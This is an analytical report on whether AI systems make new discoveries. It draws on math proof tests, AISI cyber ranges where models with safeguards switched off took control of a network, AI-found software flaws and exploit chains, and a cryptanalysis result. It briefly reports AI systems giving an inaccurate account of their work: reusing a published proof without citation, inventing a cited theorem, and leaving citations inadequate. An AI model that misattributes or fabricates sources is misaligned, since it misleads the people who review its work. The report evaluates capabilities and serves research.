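An AI that solves a problem once may not solve it reliably. When Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A system with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so AI can have solved the range and still usually fail at it. A few weeks later, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of the model had doubled the success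 rate and had also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Going from three successes to six on The Last Ones made an existing ability more dependable. AI had never completed Cooling Tower before, so that success is a better candidate for a new ability, though not necessarily for a new idea.

It is tempting to assume that the last items to fall are the ones people find hardest. This was true of Cybench in 2024, but it is less true of newer tests. The security company Irregular has a suite called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and it sorts the challenges into four grades. These are the success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

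| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the older of the two OpenAI models, did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, so only that grade matched the human ranking.

### Does a perfect score signal discovery?

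A model can saturate every test by applying known techniques, because these are enough to find any flaw that the organisers planted. A system that was only getting faster and more reliable would therefore saturate the tests too. Saturation alone, like a single record score, is about as likely whether or not a model can make new discoveries, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

However, a test question whose answer the organisers already know can still require an idea that is new to the person sitting the test. It would be odd to call solving a hard olympiad problem routine, for example. In Boden's terms, the idea is new to the solver though not to history, and an AI that regularly had such ideas would be likely to have some that were new to everyone. If the last items on a test require ideas of this kind, solving them would be evidence that AI is moving towards new discoveries.

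Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the difficulty of the 2025 Olympiad problem by problem. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rates olympiad problems for difficulty, rated the five problems that AI solved at 5 to 25 points and the sixth at 50. Only two other problems since 2000 had been that hard. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 contest happened to have none rated between 25 and 50, where a solution might have shown a new ability.

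Epoch AI concluded that all five solved problems had a "just do what's obvious" style. The hardest gave a condition about divisibility that held for all positive whole numbers, and it can be solved by the natural step of trying particular numbers, especially primes. The easiest asked about lines covering a triangle of dots. A person can see that one line has to run along an edge, so removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The models reached the same result through paragraphs of algebra, which was a different and longer approach but not a cleverer one.

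No language model found the answer to the sixth problem, which asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that could cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and every column. The correct answer is 2,112, well below the naive answer of 4,048. Epoch AI thought the problem needed abstraction and creativity combined with a long chain of steps.

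AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's AlphaProof solved a problem from the 2024 contest that Chen rated at 40, and in May 2025 another Google system solved one rated at 30. The gold medals impressed Epoch AI because the models were reliable. They had only one submission for each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

The perfect olympiad scores of July 2026 are better evidence than the gold medals, because they leave no hard problem on the exam unsolved. But they came too late to be much use as a warning, since OpenAI's model had refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances two months earlier, in May.

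The gold medals of 2025 came before the first important proof by AI, but Epoch AI's analysis suggests they were weak evidence at the time that one was coming. Mathematical ability was rising throughout, so almost any milestone along the way would have preceded the proof, whether or not it gave good reason to expect one.

### Answers that nobody had published

The mathematicians behind First Proof dealt with part of this problem by choosing questions whose answers existed but were not public. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* explains that the ten questions in the first round, in February 2026, were lemmas, which are results proved on the way to a larger one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. But the organisers did no formal grading and could not verify how much people had helped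 the AI. One of them, Lauren Williams of Harvard, estimates that AI solved around six to eight, as quoted in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026).

In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours and a single attempt with no human help. About 30 specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The organisers had screened the problems beforehand by trying them on several models. They dropped one because it followed immediately from a published result, and another because a model's search had found a reference that nearly answered it.

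Before the test, each contributor described in writing what was new in their proof and how long it had taken them. Researchers can use these descriptions to examine which kinds of problem AI solved, as well as how many.

A third round followed in October under similar rules. ProofCouncil did best in both graded rounds. It is a harness, meaning software that calls existing models many times and checks their work. OpenAI also entered its latest public model without a harness.

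| Round | Longest proof allowed | Solved by at least one system | ProofCouncil | OpenAI's model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | about 6 to 8 of 10 (ungraded) | – | – |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 7 of 10 | 6, for $3,186 | 5, for $117 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 10 of 10 | 9, for $1,888 | 7, for $36 |

Server errors stopped ProofCouncil from answering one of the June problems, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best model's score as six or seven.

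The June headline figure of seven problems solved out of ten also leaves out many failed attempts. The four systems submitted 39 solutions, of which 17 passed. Only one problem was solved by all four systems, and two of the seven were solved only by ProofCouncil.

Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a problem about Möbius bands, which are strips joined at the ends with a half twist. He had already published a proof that a paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he restated the question so that nobody could apply his theorem directly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, and all three did so by translating his published proof into the new setting. One reused his terminology and even the letters he had chosen as labels, without mentioning his paper. (It also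 came up with an arrangement of six triangles that surprised the referees, so the solution was not all borrowed.)

ProofCouncil's best result was on whether a system described by an equation for heat flow with random noise can have more than one long-run statistical pattern. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks and a mix of specialists to solve it. ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one such pattern, and along the way established a stronger result than they had. It used an existing tool in a different way than they had, and otherwise followed a classical route. All three referees judged the proof novel and essentially flawless. On the scale used here, it is a good new combination of known methods.

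No system solved the problem from Larry Guth of MIT, about how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. A referee wrote that ProofCouncil's partial solution had some of Guth's ideas, "but not the most novel idea in the solution". OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers.

The contributors' statements show how poorly human effort predicted these results. Guth estimated that his proof took about two weeks, at a third of his working time. Another problem, about lattices, took two mathematicians four to five months, and two of the systems produced essentially flawless proofs. ChatGPT's proof followed the same general strategy as the human one, though a referee described it as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On these two problems, the results depended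 on whether the central step was new, not on how long people had spent looking for it. Two problems are very thin evidence, but few other tests record enough to make the comparison.

By October, each problem in the new set had been solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra seven. The other three systems scored four, three and zero, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). One of them, MerLean, was partly built on GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model did alone, so a score depends on the whole system and not just its model. The system that scored zero was built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

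The October result does not prove that the barrier in Guth's problem had gone. The ten problems were different from those in June and may not have been equally hard. In June, the organisers had asked referees to assess novelty as well as correctness. In October, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution. The later round therefore provides clear evidence of how many problems AI could solve, but much less clear evidence of how original the solutions were.

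Attribution matters here because a proof that borrows an argument without citing it looks more original than it is. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten October solutions had adequate citations. In Schwartz's case the deception, if it was deception, could not last because he was there to recognise his own labels. With a company announcement, months might pass before anyone who could recognise the borrowed argument read it.

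OpenAI's model alone cost about $23 per correct solution in June and about $5 in October. This drop counts as speed-up, and it happened while the set of solvable problems was growing.

### Problems that nobody had solved

First Proof's questions already had answers, but they were unpublished. In January 2026 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that professional mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to answer. Any correct answer to one of these is therefore new, though the method used to find it may not be.

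Epoch AI followed this in September with a stricter test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 significant problems left by Erdős that were still open in August. The organisers wrote each one in Lean and allowed $300 of computing per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and that four other models solved none.

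Unlike company announcements, this is a complete record of attempts. The success rate, two out of 68, is about 3%, not far above the 1% or 2% that Tao had guessed for problems of this sort. With only two successes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. But even a low rate matters when the whole test costs at most about $20,000 per model, because anyone with a larger budget can try more problems.

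Other tests give higher figures. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 14% of them on average, and every other configuration solved less than 8%. Either the different problems or the different marking could explain the gap by itself. Evaluators judged the answers without reference solutions, whereas a computer verified both of the Erdős proofs. First Proof's referees often found confidently written proofs with a hole at the hardest step, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

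In both tests, people choose problems that they find interesting. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead takes conjectures at random from recent papers. A random sample is the right way to approach Tao's unanswered question about how many open problems would be solved if someone tried every known technique on all of them. If the success rate were much higher on ordinary conjectures than on famous ones, much of AI's apparent discovery might consist of solving problems that experts had neglected.

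None of these tests measures the highest grade of novelty, a new concept or question, because the organisers supply the questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas should say than to prove them. Abouzaid and colleagues admit that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

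### A network with no planted way in

Computer security's version of an open problem is a network with no planned route for the attacker. Most of AISI's ranges are like long capture-the-flag tasks. AISI describes them as simulated networks in which experts arrange the vulnerabilities into a chain for the attacker to follow. The institute tried to build one network, Zero Energy, without such a chain. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route that nobody put there.

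*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for privileged administration. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI gave the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research area.

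| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results are far more consistent than those on The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage 12 out of 12 only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin.

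AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen anything like this in its earlier ranges.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks,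 did not rely on cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The last of these is the most awkward, because an accidental weakness makes the network more like one with a planted weakness than its designers intended. The 23 successes don't help much with this, since they all took place on the same network and may have depended on the same mistake. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time on that network. The mistake therefore did not make the network easy, and the difference between the models' results is good evidence that the ability itself had changed.

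It is unclear whether this result amounts to discovery. Familiar techniques may have been enough even though no route had been planted. Skilled human testers often get into well-defended networks by combining weaknesses of known kinds, and the two Astra models may have done the same with unusual persistence. Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques for the obstacles they met, which would put the result higher on the scale. AISI's own account, though, describes a process of hypotheses and experiments, which can also lead researchers to something their colleagues have known for years.

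The most cautious reading is that the models used new combinations of known methods on a network nobody had attacked before, with no hint that a way in existed. Even that is more than any CTF score can establish. A stronger claim of novelty would require outside specialists to examine the techniques and look for precedents, as First Proof's referees did with the proofs. AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, but that rating concerns how much harm a model could do, and a model can be very dangerous without producing a new idea.

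## Vulnerabilities found in real software

When an AI model finds an unreported flaw in real software, it cannot simply have remembered the answer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give this as a reason for testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on real programs, since the model had mostly saturated their benchmarks. But no organiser counts the failed attempts on real software, so most of the evidence consists of successes.

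### What the public records contain

The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known flaw a number, a short description and a list of affected products, and often credits whoever reported it. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts the underlying mistakes into categories, so analysts can count the flaws of each kind found in a year. Software maintainers also publish their own advisories. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the size of each payment roughly indicates how serious the flaw was.

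One CVE entry can cover many flaws, so counting entries can understate how many were found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox 150 came with three entries for flaws found internally, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. Some other browser makers create no entries for flaws they find themselves.

Credits can also mislead, because a model may have found a flaw that is credited to a person. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that outside researchers now use AI extensively to look for flaws.

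Many vulnerabilities stay unpublished for months because finders usually wait until the maintainers have a fix. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's team had found with Mythos Preview. Stanislav Fort, founder of the AI security company AISLE, counted three public CVEs each for Anthropic and AISLE in one release cycle of the operating system FreeBSD. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he acknowledges that both companies may have unpublished finds, so the equal counts are weak evidence of the real totals. Criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to report the vulnerabilities they find.

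The catalogues do not record failed searches. When Mozilla's engineers read their AI system's logs, they saw many attempts to break out of Firefox's protections by a route that human researchers had used before but that an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked. Outsiders know about these failures only because Mozilla chose to mention them.

### The rise in volume

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Google's researchers had given the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems that remained unfixed. This search for variants of known flaws was designed to speed up routine work, though the flaw it found was new.

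DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which automated systems searched open-source programs for planted flaws. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* reports that the best systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25% in the 2024 semifinals. In the 2025 final, they found 86% and patched 68%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was $152 per task.

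Firefox has the best month-by-month data. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 Firefox files in two weeks and reported 112 bugs. All were real, but only 22 became CVEs. Mozilla's engineers then built their own system around the models and later switched it to Mythos Preview. Mozilla made an average of 21.5 security fixes a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* reports 31 fixes in April 2025, 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

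Mozilla published enough detail to break down the April figure by discovery method. The three middle figures are approximate because Mozilla said only that each was roughly a third of 111.

| Source of the find | Firefox security fixes, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
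| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Of the 271 flaws in the first row, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It bases that rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview has found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws across many programs. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. That is reassuring about those reports, but the total is still an extrapolation.

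The increase has continued. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. PostgreSQL, a major database system, released its 2026 version two months late, and Willison attributes the delay mainly to the large number of AI-reported flaws.

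### Why more flaws need not mean new ideas

The number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look. Aggarwal and Singh illustrate this with a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a team searches a program, finds n₁ flaws and removes them, then searches again with equal effort and finds n₂. If each search catches the same fraction of the flaws present, the program started with

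N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

flaws. In their example, a team finds 80 and then 60. It is catching a quarter of the flaws each time, so there were about 320 to begin with. An AI system then finds 800 and 720. It is catching only a tenth each time, and the estimate rises to 8,000.

The larger estimate doesn't mean that the second program is worse. If both searches covered the same code, the first team's method could never have reached most of the flaws, which a raw count wouldn't reveal. But the formula doesn't show whether people had missed those flaws because the flaws were hard to understand or because nobody had time to read that part of the code. It would give the same estimate if all 8,000 were buffer overflows, a well-known kind of flaw.

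Human effort also rose in April. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's campaign. Even without any of the finds from its AI system, Mozilla would have fixed about 78 flaws that month, over three times the 2025 average. (Some of the outside reports may have come from AI too.)

Most new flaws are variants of old ones, and CSET considers language models well suited to finding variants because they generalise from patterns in their training data. The huge number of flaws found is strong evidence that AI has changed the work of finding them, but that number would be about as likely if AI were only speeding up routine work as if it were making new discoveries.

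### Signals closer to novelty

Securin compared 186 CVEs credited to AI with all 40,323 CVEs from 2026 and found a different mix of flaws. Memory corruption made up 50.1% of the weaknesses in the AI group and 18.4% in the full set. Injection flaws, where a program runs data as commands, made up 4.2% and 23.0%. The same article elsewhere gives the memory corruption figures as 57.7% and 19.0%, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the gap is large either way. If AI were only repeating human work faster, one might expect the two mixes to be the same.

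Securin treats this gap as evidence that AI adds more than speed, but Carlini and colleagues give more ordinary reasons why most of the flaws they found were memory errors. They examined critical software, much of it written in C and C++, where such errors are possible. Decades of auditing had already removed the trivial ones, so finding the rest was a good test. Standard tools can confirm a memory error automatically, and the team had long experience with this kind of flaw. Most of these reasons concern which software people had the model examine and which flaws they could confirm.

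A fair comparison would use vulnerabilities that AI and humans found in the same program. Curl comes close to testing the explanation in the opposite case, because its developers have built in checks that systematically prevent common memory mistakes. When someone ran Mythos on curl in May, it reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

The age of a flaw might be a better signal. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed with millions of files. Mozilla lists Firefox flaws that were 15 and 20 years old. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw points to a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier methods, because every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it.

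But a flaw can also go undetected for years because nobody looked at it closely. The search that found the old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

Curl is useful again here because both people and other AI tools have reviewed it thoroughly. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, those tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Mythos then analysed 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to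 Mythos because, as he noted, those tools had already found the easier bugs. It also rests on a single scan of one program.

Another signal is a model's ability to combine several flaws in one attack. A single serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs web pages inside a restricted process that an attacker must then escape. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a web browser attack that combined four vulnerabilities. This takes planning, since exploiting each flaw must give the attacker something needed to exploit the next. But skilled attackers have combined flaws for years, so this is at most a new combination of known methods, much like the models' success on AISI's Zero Energy network.

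There is good evidence that AI models quickly got better at exploiting known software flaws. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same set of known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked each to turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview 181 times. The comparison does not show that any of the 181 exploits used a new technique.

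Design flaws are harder to find than coding flaws by running a large number of tests alone. A coding flaw makes a program do something its author never intended, such as writing outside its own memory, and a tool can often detect this when the program runs. A program with a design flaw does what its author intended, but that behavior is unsafe. For example, an online shop that accepts the same discount code any number of times may never crash, so finding the flaw requires understanding what the shop is for.

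CSET lists business-logic flaws like this one among those that automated techniques struggle to find. AI has begun to find some flaws that call for similar judgement. Mozilla describes one Firefox report that required reasoning about how far a privileged part of the browser should trust the data it received, and says such reasoning is difficult to automate. If design flaws made up a growing share of the vulnerabilities AI finds, that would be better evidence of a change than a growing total. Even so, most design flaws are new instances of kinds that security specialists have already categorised.

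### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it considered the model dangerously capable. Fort responded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by testing small, cheap models on the software flaws described in Anthropic's announcement. He concluded that the model matters less than the system around it, which chooses what to examine and checks the answers. Fort's company, AISLE, sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion, as Anthropic does in the opposite one.

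Much of the dispute is about how much information Fort gave the models. For a flaw in FreeBSD, he gave them the single function that contained it, explained what the function did, and told them which value came from the network. All eight models found the flaw. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, whereas Mythos had started with the haystack. Fort himself wrote that his tests did not measure whether the models could search a whole program.

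In a follow-up, Fort, in *System Over Model*, removed most of that help. He wrote a simple scanner that sent every file to a cheap model, with prompts tuned to common kinds of memory flaw, and then had the model recheck its own findings over several rounds. These are the main results from both articles:

| What the models examined | Result |
|---|---|
| The flawed FreeBSD function alone | 8 of 8 models found the flaw |
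| The same function before and after the fix, with no rechecking | Reported as flawed in 18 of 18 runs before and 12 of 18 after |
| The code around the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | 1 of 8 models worked out the full problem |
| The whole FreeBSD file before and after the fix, with rechecking | Flaw reported in 13 of 18 runs before and 1 of 18 after |
| About 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel | Hundreds of candidates; several of the best 30 to 40 were real bugs |

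The small models called the flawed function flawed every time, but the second row shows that they also called the corrected one flawed in two runs out of three. The likelihood ratio of such a report is therefore only 1.5. If one function in a thousand had a flaw, a model with those rates would raise more than 600 false alarms for each real flaw it found. The false alarm rate might be lower on ordinary code, since a corrected function closely resembles the flawed version. Fort accepts that this many false alarms would overwhelm maintainers, and says that this kind of noise ended curl's bug bounty.

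With a whole file and several rounds of rechecking, the ratio rises to 13. The two tests used different sets of models and only 18 runs on each side, so neither figure is precise. The improvement still supports Fort's view that the system around a model matters a great deal. But the second test counted only false reports of that one flaw, and the scan of the full kernel left hundreds of candidates, many of them wrong.

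That kernel scan is Fort's best evidence, because nobody told the model where to look. It found a memory bug about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when Fort wrote, and a smaller bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The computing for the whole follow-up article, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost under $100, which suggests that a flaw's age doesn't prove it was hard to find.

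Fort's scan did not test whether small models could match the number or severity of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found, or whether they could build working attacks. He expected his scanner to miss complex logical flaws. When he asked the models how they would get round one practical obstacle in the FreeBSD case, none proposed the solution that Mythos Preview had used. Several proposed other solutions, which he didn't try out. Fort thinks this creative step is where models like Mythos are really ahead.

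AI was therefore probably speeding up routine work when it found many of the recorded flaws. If a very cheap model can recognise a flaw after opening the right file, the flaw had survived because too few people opened that file. The OpenBSD flaw is a partial exception, since seven of the eight small models failed to work it out even when given the right code.

### Do models search differently from people?

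The security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo has asked whether models find bugs in ways that people would not, which is a different question from whether the bugs are new. A model might find an ordinary buffer overflow through reasoning no human would have followed. That could be an early sign of discoveries to come, even though nothing in the bug's CVE entry would show it.

Mozilla's experience suggests that the models had matched the best human researchers but not surpassed them. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla's engineers had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not. They also hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. This second finding is hard to check, because it is a judgement about what people could have found with enough time, made after the model had already found the bugs.

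Stenberg describes some differences in how AI tools work. They can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code does. They can draw on information about the protocols curl implements and how third-party libraries behave, and they can review code for machines the curl team can't run. A patient expert could do each of these things, but few could do them all across 178,000 lines of code.

In another batch of 45 AI findings on curl, 41 were real problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and observed that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. People usually start from something that went wrong, while a model can start from the code and find a mistake that has never had any consequences. That makes the model's search different, but not necessarily more inventive.

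Mozilla doubts that future models will find kinds of vulnerability that people cannot understand. It argues that engineers divide software like Firefox into modules so that people can reason about each part, which limits how strange its flaws can be. It warns that this could change if AI writes so much code that people no longer understand it. The argument is also less convincing for flaws in how programs interact, since the web combines products from many companies and nobody designed it as a whole.

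The models' working records would be better evidence than a list of CVEs, which contains almost no information about how each flaw was found. Specialists could read the records without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them, and say which steps surprised them. The companies that run these searches have the records.

### Has AI found a new class?

A new vulnerability class is a kind of mistake that existing categories do not cover, that can occur in many unrelated programs, and that others can look for once they know about it. SQL injection (1998) and Spectre (2018) are past examples. A new class counts as at least a new method on the scale of novelty, because it gives researchers a new way to search.

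In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that AI tools find the usual kinds of error, and that curl's developers had not seen any AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability. Three months later the security researcher James Kettle presented a possible example of AI finding something new. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, a system he built to invent techniques in his speciality, HTTP desync attacks. These attacks exploit differences in how servers determine where one web request ends and the next begins.

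Kettle's system read 138 technical specifications and split them into 15,000 fragments, which it used as inspiration for 30,000 possible attack techniques. It tried these on live systems whose owners had authorised testing and confirmed that about 700 were vulnerable. The number of working techniques may differ, since one technique can succeed against many systems, but Kettle did at least publish how many were tried.

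The project also produced Shared-Parser Confusion, which Kettle calls a genuinely new class. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, explains that the system could generate and test ideas without direction, but its strongest results came when Kettle stepped back in to decide which unusual findings to pursue. Each one he chose then became the starting point for new ideas. The published class is therefore a joint discovery by Kettle and the AI, and Kettle supplied much of the judgement about what was interesting.

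Kettle chose a field he had studied for four years so that he would recognise a rediscovery. That was sensible, and his opinion on novelty is worth more here than almost anyone else's. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) reports that the system produced methods he hadn't thought of. However, he designed the system, judged its output and named the class, and PortSwigger sells security testing tools, including one that uses AI.

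PentesterLab (2026), an outside reader, called the HTTP research good but thought the method of working with AI was the bigger lesson. It highlighted Kettle's observation that giving a model more context can make it less creative, because its output stays too close to the techniques in that context. If this is right, a system with a thorough grounding in the literature may be worse at going beyond it.

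Other researchers will determine whether Shared-Parser Confusion lasts as a category. They may find it in products that Kettle never examined, or decide that it is a variant of request smuggling under a new name. Either would take longer than the few months since August. For now it is much stronger evidence of discovery than any number of Firefox fixes, but weaker evidence than a class of vulnerability that a machine had found and recognised without help.

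### Attacks in use

Horne warned in early November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. He said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being found.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It said AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and had reduced their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026),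 the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

According to Securin, people published 37 distinct exploits for one AI-found flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, in a little over a week after the flaw's disclosure. Securin checked 185 AI-found flaws for exploitation and listed four as exploited in real attacks. That is a higher proportion than for 2026 flaws in general, but four cases are too few to establish much.

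The NCSC's reports are good evidence that criminals were using AI to work faster in the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence of what the best models could do. Most attackers can rely on known weaknesses because they only need one organisation that has failed to install an update. An attacker with a new technique would have good reason to save it for targets that resist everything else, where investigators might not recognise it.

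## AI attacks on cryptography

For each important scheme, cryptographers publish the best attack anyone has found and estimate how much work it would take, so a claimed advance can be compared with the previous best. Entries in the CVE catalogue are less useful for judging advances because they seldom show how hard a flaw was to find.

Cryptography is also a useful indicator because errors in code are easy to separate from weaknesses in mathematics. If a programmer uses the time of day to generate secret keys, an attacker can guess them, but a patch to that one product fixes the error. A weakness in a cipher's mathematics affects every product that uses the cipher, even those coded correctly, and the usual remedy is longer keys or a different cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) draws this distinction. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had already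 found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and in July 2026 the company announced that the model had found weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

Cryptographers usually state the work an attack needs as a power of two. A scheme with 64 bits of security takes about 2^64 (18 billion billion) steps to break, and each bit an attacker removes halves the work. When nobody can make progress against a full cipher, researchers study a weakened version. Many ciphers scramble a message by repeating the same operation, called a round, and an attack on a version with fewer rounds helps show how much safety margin the full cipher has. Published attacks can therefore show progress even against ciphers that nobody can break.

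These figures measure the size of an advance, not its novelty. A patient search with old tools may reduce an attacker's work far more than a clever new idea does. The record also covers only published work, and intelligence agencies employ many codebreakers who don't publish.

### Anthropic's results of July 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third round of a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency. Working with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic researcher cut HAWK's effective key size roughly in half. For a small version, HAWK-256, the estimated work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

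Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Its designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic describes the human contribution as project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Two copies of the model developed the key idea together. One copy had dismissed it as infeasible before the other found a way to make it work.

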